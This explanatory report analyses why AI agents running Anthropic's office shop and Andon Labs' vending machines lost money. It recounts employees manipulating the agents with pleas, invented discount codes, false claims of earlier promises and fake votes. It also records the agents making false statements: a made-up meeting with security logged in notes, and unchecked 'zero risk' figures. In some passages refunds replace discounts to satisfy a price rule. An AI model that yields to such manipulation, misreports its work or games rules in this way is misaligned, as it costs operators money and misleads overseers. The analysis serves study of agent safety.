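# Why AI agents that run shops can be talked into losing money, and what limits their autonomy

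## What it means to let a language model run a shop

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce more text. Since 2025, several companies have connected such models to email, price lists and stock records, given them real money and customers, and told them to turn a profit. The first well-documented case is *Project Vend*, in which the AI developer Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. A rented store and a café followed. Several of these businesses lost money, partly through ordinary bad management and partly because the models gave in to customers who pleaded for money or made up reasons why they should have it.

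An *agent* here is a language model that uses tools (email, price changes, orders) over many steps to pursue a goal. The *operator* is the person or company that deploys the agent, writes its instructions and bears its losses. In this report, an agent "decides" when the model produces text that selects one action over another, which doesn't imply that it has an inner life.

### How the agent acts

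Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Suppose a customer writes to ask whether the shop could stock a certain soft drink. The software around the model combines that message with the agent's instructions and the recent history, and passes them to the model as one long text. The model may write a reply to the customer or a request, in a fixed format, to use a tool, such as a web search for suppliers. The software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model reads the longer text and writes again. Now it might look up the cash balance, then email a wholesaler, then set a price at the checkout.

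*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. Each morning, deliveries arrive, the simulator charges rent and fees, and the agent receives a summary of cash, stock and the previous day's sales. Its 18 tools include ones for querying sales records, ordering goods, changing prices and sending staff to refill a machine at 35 yuan a visit. When the agent ends the day, the simulator works out what customers bought.

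The agent knows the shop only through the text it receives, so if it wrongly believes a delivery has arrived, it won't discover the mistake until it checks. The model also doesn't handle money directly. Software that someone else wrote carries out its requests and can refuse them. In AutoVend, if an agent asks for a price below half or above twice the suggested one, the software rejects the request and keeps the old price. A *hard limit* is a rule like this, which software or a person enforces and the agent cannot waive.

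### Instructions, memory and scaffolding

The *system prompt* is the standing instructions that the operator gives the model. Anthropic began its first shop prompt by telling the model that it owned a vending machine and that its task was to generate profits. The model would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. Staff at Andon Labs, the AI safety company that built the shop with Anthropic, would do the physical work for an hourly fee. The part of the prompt that Anthropic published has no rules on discounts, refunds or free items. Such rules would not be a hard limit, because a system prompt is text that only makes some of the model's outputs much more likely than others.

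The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. Engineers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Customer messages, tool results and the model's own reasoning all take up space in the window, and a shop generates a lot of all three. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a single simulated vending machine. Most runs used around 25 million tokens, but the agent saw only the last 30,000 at any one step. Later models can read far more at once, but the tests have grown too. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the successor as a full simulated year spread over many millions of tokens. Anthropic reports that models retrieve information less accurately as the window fills, so a bigger window doesn't guarantee good recall.

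The software therefore has to remove old text. It may drop the text, or have the model summarise it and start again from the summary, which engineers call compaction. Both methods lose detail, so the agent must keep notes in a file outside the window. AutoVend's agents get a notebook of 6,000 characters, roughly two printed pages, for half a year of trading. A promise the agent made to a customer on Monday, or a resolution to stop handing out discount codes, affects Friday's decisions only if it is still in the window or the agent wrote it down and looks it up.

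Agents don't automatically look up the notes they save. Backlund and Petersson found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, their best performer, wrote long daily summaries to its scratchpad and never retrieved them. They also found no clear correlation between when the context window filled up and when a run began to fail, so forgetting cannot fully explain why these agents fail.

*Scaffolding* is the software around the model: its tools, notes, procedures and checks. Anthropic attributed many of the first shop's mistakes to having too little of it. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's December report on the shop's second phase, describes a simple improvement to the inventory system. The company changed it so that the agent could always see what it had paid for each item, which helped without requiring any new skill from the model.

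### Which decisions the agent gets

"Running a shop" is a bundle of decisions, and they go wrong in different ways.

| Decision | What the agent controls | How it can lose money |
|---|---|---|
| What to stock | The choice of products | Goods that nobody buys |
| How much to order | Quantities and timing | Surplus that expires, or empty shelves |
| Price | The normal price of each item | A price below cost loses money on every sale |
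| Discounts | Exceptions for one customer or for a group | Thin margins, and other customers who ask for the same |
| Refunds and store credit | Money or goods handed back after a sale | The revenue goes, and often the goods have gone too |
| Hiring | Paid work by people | Wages, and breaches of employment law |
| Contracts | Promises about the future | A commitment that outlasts the conversation, at a price nobody yet knows |

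An operator can hand over some of these without the others. Engineers have graded automation by level for decades; the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines five levels. At the first, a person does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the fourth, the agent asks for approval only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. At the fifth, the person can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

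A single level of autonomy for the whole agent is too coarse for a shop, though. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software security, instead sets a maximum level for each class of action, and this approach suits shops well too. An agent might set the price of crisps on its own, propose orders for a person to approve, and have no power to sign anything. The second phase of Anthropic's shop worked partly like this. The agent could compare suppliers and set prices, but Anthropic gave it no means of paying, so every purchase had to go through a human.

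Where to draw these lines depends a good deal on which actions an operator can undo. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which is a design choice, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself. A wrong price on an unsold item costs almost nothing if somebody corrects it within the hour, but the shop won't get back an item that was given away and has left the building.

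*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines an agent's allowed autonomy by how much accountability an organisation is willing to assume for what the agent does, not by the agent's skill. By that definition, an operator can sensibly keep contracts away from a model that drafts them very well if the operator could not absorb the loss from a single bad one.

### The arithmetic of a loss

The *margin* on an item is its price minus what the shop paid for it. A shop's profit over some period is the sum of its margins, less the costs that it pays whatever it sells:

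profit = sum over all items of (price − cost) × quantity sold − fixed costs

The formula assumes that the shop sells what it buys. Buying stock turns cash into goods of the same value, so unsold goods are not yet a loss. The shop loses money when goods expire or leave the shop for less than they cost. Shi and colleagues tell their agents in the system prompt that only selling above unit cost raises the value of the business.

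If an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $15, the shop makes a profit of $5. A 25% discount takes $3.75 off the price and leaves a profit of $1.25, so it removes three quarters of the profit.

Now the agent gives one unit away. The shop is out the $10 that it paid. At full price, two further sales earn this back. At the discounted price it takes eight. In general, if *p* is the price, *c* the cost and *d* the discount as a fraction, the number of sales needed to pay for one free unit is

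*n* = *c* / (*p*(1 − *d*) − *c*)

and this number climbs very steeply as the discount grows. At 30% off it is twenty sales. At a third off the margin is zero, and no number of sales will do it. A refund to a customer who keeps the item has the same effect as a gift, since the shop ends up without the money and without the goods.

This is why small concessions can make a shop lose money. If eight out of nine customers pay the discounted price and the ninth persuades the agent to give them the item free, the shop has made no profit, even before paying rent.

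### Three causes of loss

An *unforced error* is a money-losing decision that nobody talked the agent into. AutoVend runs contain many, and they are easy to identify because the simulation has no customers who can write to the agent. In one run, the model Kimi K3 ordered another 80 units of a product although the warehouse already held 2,158 unexpired units and none had sold for a month. Agents make unforced errors in real shops too. The agent in Anthropic's office priced some metal cubes below cost because it quoted prices without researching them.

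*Persuasion* is getting the agent to change a decision by argument, pleading or pressure, without new facts that justify the change. Anthropic's employees coaxed numerous discount codes out of the same agent over the company's chat system. (Why this works as well as it does is a question for later, once more cases are on the table.)

*False context* means invented facts, rules, roles or documents that make a losing decision look correct. During the shop's second phase, a staff member claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's new AI manager, and the agent accepted the claim without evidence.

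Persuasion and false context can be hard to tell apart, because people who plead also tend to make claims. A workable test is to suppose that everything the customer wrote is true and ask whether the operator would then want the agent to agree. If a customer asks for a free drink because he has had a hard week, that is persuasion, since the shop has no reason to pay for his drink even if the week was hard. If he falsely claims that head office has approved free drinks for everyone today, that is false context, since the agent would be right to hand over the drink if the claim were true. An agent that believes this claim is reasoning correctly from wrong information.

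Facts of that sort are hard for an agent to check, because the operator's instructions, a customer's complaint and a supplier's invoice all reach the model as text in the same window. A chat system may attach a name to a message, but the name does not establish what that person may authorise, and a real employee can cite a rule that does not exist. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes how models infer roles and authority from language, so a model that reads "I am the administrator" has to interpret the claim even when it cannot verify it. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email and chat accounts and invited twenty researchers to try to break them. Some of the agents followed instructions from people who were not their owners. A human shop assistant can also be lied to, but she probably knows the owner's voice and can ring to ask. An agent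 can check with the operator only if the operator has built it a way to do so.

Each cause calls for a different remedy, so an operator who misreads the cause will choose the wrong one. Better information and procedures help with unforced errors. For example, the operator can show the agent the purchase cost and make it check the stock before it orders. These measures do little against persuasion, because the agent may know exactly what an item cost and still give it away. To prevent that, the operator has to make the model firmer or take the decision away from it. Even a firm agent will act on a forged document if it believes the document, so the claim needs to be checked against a record that the customer cannot write to. Such checks can introduce errors of their own. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested automated guards on the same operations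 with and without valid permission, and found that a second reviewer removed some errors but also rejected properly authorised requests.

Many real losses have more than one cause. Suppose the agent with the $15 item has no record of what the shop paid for it, and a customer pleads for a discount and gets 40% off. The sale brings in $9, which is $1 less than the item cost. The agent gave the discount because the customer pleaded, and without a record of the cost it couldn't tell that it was selling at a loss.

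A hard limit on price is attractive because it would have stopped that sale whatever the cause. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) explains that such rules are much easier to enforce than rules about permission, because whether an action stays within a budget has a yes or no answer, while a user's intent can only be estimated. But someone has to choose the limit. AutoVend's software rejects any price below half the suggested one, and its drinks carry assumed margins of 30 to 40%, so a drink sold at the lowest permitted price still loses money. Setting the floor at cost would prevent that loss, but it would also stop the agent from selling milk below cost the day before it expires.

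## Anthropic's first office shop, spring 2025

Anthropic's shop was a small refrigerator in the company's San Francisco lunchroom, with baskets stacked on top and an iPad for self-checkout. It ran from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which staff nicknamed Claudius to tell it apart from more ordinary uses of Claude. Anthropic had not trained it specially to run a shop.

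### What the agent controlled

Claudius decided what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. It had a web search tool, an email tool, a place to keep notes and control over the checkout prices. It used Slack, the company's chat system, to talk with customers, nearly all of whom were Anthropic employees. Besides the instructions about profit and bankruptcy, the system prompt included the capacity of the machine (about ten products per slot) and the storeroom (about 30 of each product), with an instruction not to order far more than that. Anthropic also told the agent that it could sell more unusual things than office snacks.

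The agent's email tool could not send real email. When the agent wrote to a wholesaler, the message went to Andon Labs, whose staff played the wholesaler without telling the agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* reports that Andon's founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, also brought the goods to the office and filled the fridge. People therefore handled every purchase, but they don't seem to have used this to protect the shop's profits, since the order behind its worst loss went through.

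The fridge had no lock, and Vedomosti points out that customers helped themselves and paid through a mobile payment service, and that the agent had no way to detect theft. An employee who talked the agent into a free bag of chips could have taken one without asking, so many of these customers were probably playing with the agent more than trying to save money.

### How it lost a fifth of its money

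The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to TIME. The steepest drop came from tungsten cubes. Tungsten is so dense that a 1.5-inch cube weighs about a kilogram. An employee half-jokingly asked whether the shop could get one, and colleagues took up the joke and asked for cubes too. The agent ordered around 40, which ended up as paperweights around the office, and sold most of them at a loss.

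Gideon Lewis-Kraus writes in his New Yorker article *What Is Claude?* that an accidental fire sale of cubes cut the shop's net worth by 17% on a single day in April. If the shop still had close to its original $1,000 that morning, it lost about $170 on the cubes, most of its loss for the whole period. Anthropic published a graph of the shop's net worth but didn't break down the losses by cause, so it is hard to say how much of the rest came from bad prices and how much from discounts and gifts.

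The shop lost the most money on the cubes, even though they were the product its customers were most excited about. The customers may have been joking, but they were willing to pay, and Anthropic thought such items could have had high margins.

### Mistakes that nobody talked it into

The agent quoted prices for the cubes without first finding out what they would cost. Vedomosti blames the builders, because the inventory system at that time didn't let the agent look up what it had paid for an item. This is a fair but partial excuse, since the agent could have searched the web for prices and saved them in its notes.

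The agent also missed a profitable sale that it had the tools to make. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the United States. The agent replied that it would keep the request in mind for future inventory decisions. If it had bought the six-pack and sold it for $100, it would have made $85 before delivery costs, about two fifths of the shop's total loss. The net-worth curve doesn't include missed sales like this, so it makes the agent's performance look somewhat better than it was.

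The agent also charged $3.00 for a can of Coke Zero next to an employee fridge that had the same drink for free, and it kept charging $3.00 after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price in response to high demand only once in five weeks, when a type of mandarin went from $2.50 to $2.95. It tracked its stock and reordered when supplies ran low, so it was weaker at pricing than at managing inventory.

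For a time it also told customers to send their payments through the payment app Venmo to an account that did not exist. Engineers call this *hallucination*, which means that a model states a made-up detail as confidently as a true one. This error is expensive in a shop because even a sale at a good price earns nothing if the money goes to the wrong place.

On 31 March, the agent made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails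 to Anthropic's security team. It then wrote in its notes that security had told it the whole thing was an April Fool's joke, at a meeting that never took place. Only after this did it stop claiming to be a person. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off.

### Discounts, gifts and invented promises

The agent handed out discount codes on Slack and let many other customers use those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

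Kevin Troy, who worked on the project at Anthropic, told TIME that employees often won discounts by arguing that it was unfair to refuse them a code when a colleague had one. The argument works partly because a shop should treat its customers alike, other things being equal. But the agent could also have done that by cancelling the colleague's code, which the customers didn't suggest. Once the agent accepts the argument, each discount becomes a reason to give another. In the earlier example, the shop buys an item for $10 and sells it for $15. If one customer gets 25% off and nine colleagues then get the same, the discounts total $37.50, which equals the profit on seven and a half full-price sales.

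Some customers also gave the agent false information. According to Lewis-Kraus, employees made up discount codes, and one of them got 100% off. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, said a member of his team tricked the agent out of $200 by claiming it had earlier committed to a discount. CBS doesn't date the incident but describes such scams as common in the early days of the business. If it happened in the first five weeks, the $200 was about equal to the shop's whole net loss.

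The $200 claim also shows how one weakness makes another worse. An honest shopkeeper would honour a discount they had promised, so the agent needed a way to check whether it had made the promise. But it had no customer database, and it had promised discounts to so many people that one more forgotten promise was quite believable. A shop that never gave discounts could have dismissed the claim without checking.

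### The employee discount

The agent also gave Anthropic employees 25% off. One employee asked whether this was wise when "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees."

The employee was right. A shop usually offers a group discount to win customers who wouldn't otherwise buy, while everyone else pays full price. Suppose the shop sells 100 of the $15 items. At full price, its profit is $500. If ten of the buyers qualify for the discount, the profit is $462.50, and a few extra sales will cover the difference. If 99 qualify, the profit falls to $128.75, and the shop would have to sell nearly four times as many items to get back to $500, in an office where most of the possible customers already knew about the fridge.

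The agent replied, "You make an excellent point!" and acknowledged that most of its customers were Anthropic employees. After more discussion, it announced a plan to simplify its prices and eliminate discount codes, but within days it was offering codes again.

This may have a more mundane explanation than the weakness of will or dishonesty it would suggest in a human manager. Talking to a model in this way does not retrain it, so the same model that had handed out the earlier codes handled the next request for a discount. The plan to stop existed only as text, which may not have been in the model's input at the time. Nobody changed the checkout to refuse discounts, either.

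The agent may have forgotten its plan. Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this phase. Or the plan may still have been in the context window, but the next customer's plea outweighed it. We can't tell which without the text the model had in front of it when it offered the first new discount, and Anthropic's published account doesn't go into that. Some later evidence suggests that forgetting isn't the full explanation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven vending machines in the offices of several companies, lists discounts given against explicit instructions as a common mistake. It also reports that reminding an agent of its profit goal helped counter exploitative requests. That fits both explanations, because a reminder restores a goal that has dropped out of the window and adds weight to one that is still there.

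The agent may not have weighed the criticism, and may have agreed to stop giving out discount codes for the same reason it gave them out, which was that someone asked. "You make an excellent point!" would then be the same behaviour as the discounts. The Coke Zero is a problem for this explanation, since the agent did not cut the price or drop the drink when a customer criticised it. Possibly the agent agrees easily when it can satisfy the person in its next message, but is less likely to make a change that it has to keep up for weeks.

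Whichever of these is right, an operator shouldn't be much reassured when an agent admits a mistake and promises to do better. The prices it charges the following week are much better evidence of whether it has changed. To make the change last, the operator has to put it somewhere persistent, such as the system prompt or the checkout software.

### Why it refused methamphetamine and not discounts

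The agent did some of the job well. When an employee asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products. When another suggested taking advance orders for special items, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to do that.

The agent also refused some requests, including employees' attempts to buy methamphetamine. Lewis-Kraus reports that when somebody asked about broadswords and flails, it answered that medieval weapons weren't suitable for a vending machine. Anthropic says the agent also refused to give instructions for producing harmful substances. Anthropic had added no sophisticated new safeguards against manipulation for the experiment, so these refusals presumably came from the model's ordinary training. Because the model could refuse some requests, a complete inability to say no can't explain the discounts.

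In a passage that Longreads' *What Is Claude?* (2026) reproduces, Lewis-Kraus compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but respects certain limits. He wasn't writing about this model's prices, but the comparison helps explain why the agent refused some requests and gave way on price. Selling drugs breaks a limit of that kind, while giving a colleague 25% off a bag of chips breaks no law and hurts only the shop. The agent's client was the operator, who wanted a profit, but the people who wrote to it all day were customers, who wanted lower prices. An assistant that has learned to help whoever is talking to it will tend to side with the customers.

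Discounts are also harder to judge than a request for methamphetamine, which the agent can refuse without any other information. Shops do give discounts, and whether a particular one is foolish depends on what the item cost, how many other people have the same deal and whether this customer would have paid full price. The agent often lacked those facts. A customer can also ask for a small discount and come back later for more, so that no single request seems large enough to refuse.

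These explanations are plausible, but this shop offers little evidence for choosing among them. Anthropic gave only a handful of examples of refusals, and did not report how many harmful requests employees made or how hard they pushed. An employee who asked the shop for a flail probably did not push very hard.

### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests immediately. It also blamed inadequate scaffolding. In the near term, it suggested firmer prompts, regular structured reflection on how the business was doing, better search tools and a system for tracking dealings with each customer. In the longer term, it thought developers might train models directly on business decisions by rewarding sound ones.

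Helpfulness training would explain the discounts and gifts, and the lack of visible purchase costs helps explain the price of the cubes. Neither does much to explain why the agent didn't act on the Irn-Bru offer. The customer was offering more than six times the online price, so selling the drinks would have been both helpful and profitable, and the agent's search tool was good enough to find Dutch chocolate milk. This looks more like plain bad judgement, and making the model less eager to please wouldn't fix it.

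The helpfulness explanation is also a hypothesis that this phase did not test. A test would compare the same shop under two models that differed only in this training, or at least under two prompts, one much firmer about prices, but Anthropic ran only one model in one shop. Andon Labs, after running its later machines on six different models, calls all of its agents "very sycophantic", meaning that they flatter and agree too readily, and also attributes this to training for use as chatbots. This is good evidence that the behaviour is not peculiar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, but weaker evidence about the cause, because Andon Labs had no agent without such training for comparison. Anthropic's later changes don't isolate the cause either, because it introduced newer models, better tools and an AI chief executive in the same second phase.

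Anthropic concedes that the shop's customers, its own employees, are not typical, and that they tried to make the agent misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. At Andon Labs' later sites, people usually made several such attempts every day, and Andon Labs accepts that this makes the tests somewhat less realistic. Workers in an ordinary office would surely push less hard, and many would never think of inventing a discount code. But Anthropic's employees mostly wanted to amuse themselves and get a small item such as a paperweight. Strangers who could make real money might be more persistent, and they would have no reason to tell the operator afterwards how they had tricked the agent.

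Petersson, who restocked the fridge himself, told PYMNTS that contact with human customers was the biggest reason the agent did worse in the office than agents had done in the Vending-Bench simulation. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because the two settings differed in many other ways, including the models Andon Labs used.

Nobody ran the same shop for five weeks with a human in charge for comparison, and a shop that competes with free cola might have struggled under anyone. Anthropic said it would not hire Claudius, which seems right, since a competent manager would have checked the price of tungsten before ordering 40 cubes. The company was still optimistic about AI managers, because an agent only has to be competitive with human performance at a lower cost. That argument has some merit, since a loss of $200 is less than most people would charge to look after a shop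 for five weeks. But the loss was small because the shop was small, and a business that loses a fifth of its capital every five weeks will have lost half of it in under four months.

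## The same shop with better tools and an AI chief executive

Anthropic kept the shop open after its first five weeks and tried to fix what had gone wrong. By December 2025, when Anthropic published the results, the business had a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London. Claudius, the agent in charge, had named the business "Vendings and Stuff". It reported to a chief executive, another language model agent that Anthropic called Seymour Cash.

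Anthropic calls this the second phase, but it kept changing the set-up throughout and admits that the two phases aren't clearly separated. This was a sensible way to improve the shop, but it makes it hard to tell which changes worked.

### What Anthropic changed

Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later on Sonnet 4.5, both stronger than its previous model. Anthropic rewrote Claudius's instructions but again did not train it specifically for shopkeeping or add special defences against manipulation.

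Most of the new tools addressed a particular failure. Claudius had lacked a customer database, so Anthropic gave it customer relationship management software, which keeps track of customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, to prevent another loss like the one on the tungsten cubes. Claudius also got a web browser so it could compare prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites.

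Payment links let Claudius collect a customer's money before ordering anything. This matters most for special orders, because a customer might request a medieval flail as a joke and lose interest after the shop has bought it, leaving the shop with an unwanted item. Payment in advance prevents that loss, but it doesn't stop Claudius from setting the price too low. Claudius could also now set itself reminders and send feedback forms.

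People still made every purchase. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said in *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that he and Petersson looked at big purchases but were lenient, and would refuse only something like a $6,000 titanium cube that a customer had tricked the agent into ordering. A check like that protects a shop from a single ruinous order, but losses from many slightly unprofitable orders can still add up.

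Anthropic also made Claudius follow a procedure when customers asked for new products. In the first phase, Claudius tended to reply straight away with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. Anthropic now instructed it to check both with its research tools first. Prices went up and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic says it had rediscovered why bureaucracy matters, and counts the procedure among the changes that helped most.

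The procedure was only an instruction, but it worked where Claudius's own resolution to stop giving discounts had not. One likely reason is that the check puts a fact into the model's context window before the model answers the customer. A model that has just read that a wholesaler charges $40 is less likely to quote $25. A resolution to be firm adds no such number, and the agent has to apply it while talking to a customer who wants a discount.

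Finally, Anthropic added two agents, Seymour Cash and Clothius. Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and socks, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

### Where the profit came from

The shop did much better. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of weekly results for all locations combined, with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a steady profit from October onwards. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a speaker says the second part of the experiment made "a modest amount of money". Anthropic also concedes that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular products.

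The written account doesn't make clear whether the profit allows for the cost of running the models, or for the time of the people who helped when the agents got into trouble. If it leaves those out, the shop might still lose money by ordinary business accounting.

The visible purchase costs and the forced checks probably helped, since the shop did badly without them in the first phase. But it is hard to say how much each change helped, because Anthropic never tested the changes and the new model separately. The steady profits began at about the time Sonnet 4.5 became available, at the end of September 2025, so the new model could account for a good part of them.

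Clothius seems to have helped too. Its best seller was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding, which earned a margin of over 40% according to The Decoder. Clothius even made money on some kinds of tungsten cube, partly because Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them in-house. If the shop's accounts left out the price of that machine, the cubes look more profitable than they were. Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its work was clearly separated from Claudius's.

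Anthropic's employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people asked for them. Anthropic says better prompts also helped avoid unwise discounts, but it doesn't separate the two effects.

Anthropic's two accounts give different impressions of whether the chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped the shop. The video says that the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and changes were made to how they worked. The written report suggests that the shop may have made money despite Seymour Cash.

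### What the chief executive did

Seymour Cash was a *supervising agent*, a second model instance told to approve or refuse decisions by the first agent, Claudius. Anthropic hoped it would put pressure on Claudius and stop the discounts and gifts. Seymour Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel the two agents shared.

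The AI chief executive told Claudius in one message that it had to approve all financial decisions and that nothing could sell at a margin below 50%. The same message understated the gap between the quarterly revenue target of $15,000 and the revenue so far of $2,649.20 by about $64. Yet the shop sold its own branded hats at a loss of about 50%, by The Decoder's reading of the chart, and Anthropic isn't entirely sure why. The hats may not have been on sale while the margin rule was in force, but even if they were, a rule in a chat message can't block a sale at the checkout.

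After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic says that refunds and store credits gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it.

Anthropic published these changes as ratios, without the starting numbers, so outsiders can't work out whether the shop gave away less money overall. An example with the $15 item from earlier shows why the starting numbers matter. It uses invented counts of 100 discounts of 25%, 20 free items, 10 refunds and 10 store credits over some period. Only the changes to these counts follow Anthropic's figures.

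| Concession | Before | After | Revenue given up before | Revenue given up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 25% ($3.75) | 100 | 20 | $375 | $75 |
| Free item ($15) | 20 | 10 | $300 | $150 |
| Refund, customer keeps the item ($15) | 10 | 30 | $150 | $450 |
| Store credit ($15) | 10 | 20 | $150 | $300 |
| Total | 140 | 80 | $975 | $975 |

The shop makes 60 fewer concessions but gives up the same amount of revenue as before. It would have been better off if it had started with fewer refunds and credits, and worse off if it had started with more. In all three cases, an operator who tracked only discounts would have seen a large improvement.

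Some of the extra refunds may have been proper. A shop that takes payment in advance has to return the money when it can't get the item, so the new payment links would have led to some refunds. The shop also had more locations over time, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted the figures for sales. Still, Anthropic describes the refunds and credits as taking the place of discounts. This is plausible because the targets and rules were about prices and loss-making sales. An agent that sells an item at full price and refunds the customer the next day pleases the customer and still technically follows a rule against low prices.

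Seymour Cash approved roughly eight in nine of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, granting more than 800 and refusing over a hundred. Discounts still fell by 80%, perhaps because many of the approved requests were for refunds and credits, or because Claudius asked for discounts less often once it needed approval. If the second explanation is right, requiring Claudius to ask helped more than Seymour Cash's decisions on the requests.

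### Why the manager gave way

Anthropic says Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's deficiencies and blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model. A speaker in the company's video calls the two roles "just too similar". In The Indie Feed's *The Real-World AI Frontier* (2026), a summary of a later interview with Andon's founders, Petersson guesses that the models remain fundamentally helpful assistants, even when the prompt is strongly worded to make them something else.

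Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that Andon Labs had instructed a CEO agent to build a vending empire and to be evil and super-efficient, and he thought it was very focused on profits. He was probably describing Seymour Cash. If so, the prompt changed how the agent talked much more than what it approved.

In an example from Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), a customer suggested that a shop stock gym membership cards. The operations agent told its CEO that this could bring in over $500 a month "with zero risk", although it had only just begun to research the idea. The CEO, which ran on the same model, repeated both claims, praised the customer and told the agent to proceed. It did not ask where the $500 figure came from, as a useful manager would have done.

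The two agents in Anthropic's shop also tended to excite each other when left alone. Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that Claudius and Seymour Cash had been messaging each other all night about "eternal transcendence". One message celebrated the business going from nothing to $527 in nearly 13 hours, "plus an infinite pipeline". Anthropic eventually stopped this with more forceful prompts.

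The same-model explanation is plausible, but Anthropic did not test it by giving Seymour Cash a different model. Seymour Cash also refused about a hundred of Claudius's requests, so it did not simply copy Claudius's judgment. It may have lacked information as well as firmness. If it saw only Claudius's version of a customer's complaint, a tougher model might have approved many of the same refunds.

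### The onion contract

The forced checks applied to product requests. Some of the shop's worst decisions in this phase came from other kinds of requests, for which Claudius had no procedure.

A product engineer asked whether Claudius would agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions to be bought in January. Claudius and Seymour Cash both liked the idea. Seymour Cash reported that one supplier charged $0.50 to $0.80 a pound and another gave prices only on request. It chose the middle of the first supplier's range, $0.65, for a contract covering 400 pounds, or $260 in all. The engineer would buy the onions himself in January, and he and the shop would then settle the difference between the agreed price and the actual one.

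If *P* is the price per pound in January, the shop's gain in dollars is

gain = 400 × (0.65 − *P*)

At $0.80 a pound the shop pays the engineer $60, and at $0.50 he pays the shop $60. The shop handles no onions, so it earns no margin, and it charged no fee. For the shop, the contract is only a bet that onions will cost less than $0.65 a pound in January.

A bet like this could make sense for the engineer if he needed 400 pounds of onions, because it would fix what he paid, but the shop had no such need. The most the shop could gain was $260, if onions became free. Its possible loss had no upper limit, and it would owe $260 if the price reached $1.30 a pound. Even if $0.65 was a fair guess, the shop would on average earn nothing for taking this risk. The guess was also based on one supplier's current prices, which are a poor guide to the price of a harvest crop several months later.

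Another employee then told the agents about the Onion Futures Act of 1958, and Seymour Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach". Congress had passed the law after onion growers complained that speculators on the Chicago exchange caused wild price swings. Under the U.S. Code's *Sec. 13-1* (2024), contracting to sell onions for future delivery "on or subject to the rules of any board of trade" is still a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $5,000.

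Anthropic says the law bans exactly this kind of contract. The wording leaves some room for doubt, because a board of trade is roughly an organised exchange, and a private deal on Slack does not obviously use one. A shopkeeper would want a lawyer to settle that before signing, but neither agent raised the question. The contract was a bad idea even if it was legal. The agents dropped it because someone mentioned a statute, and Anthropic's account gives no sign that either agent noticed the missing fee.

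### A false election and an illegal wage

Seymour Cash nearly lost the job of chief executive to an employee before starting. Anthropic had asked employees to vote on a name for the new chief executive, and one called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without support, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and it announced that Mihir had won the election and was now the actual CEO.

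Anthropic says that the project's overseers had to take back control and give it to Seymour Cash. The Indie Feed instead reports that the human CEO resigned the next day. Either way, the joke could have lost the shop money, because a customer who becomes CEO can approve his own discounts if all financial decisions need only the CEO's approval.

Petersson remembers a bolder fraud in the same vote, or possibly another that Claudius organised, though he was hazy on the details. Someone said he had heard from Apple's chief executive that all 164,000 Apple employees supported one option. Claudius called this a great event in the history of democracy and added 164,000 votes. A rule of one vote per Slack account would have stopped both frauds, whereas being firmer about prices would not have helped.

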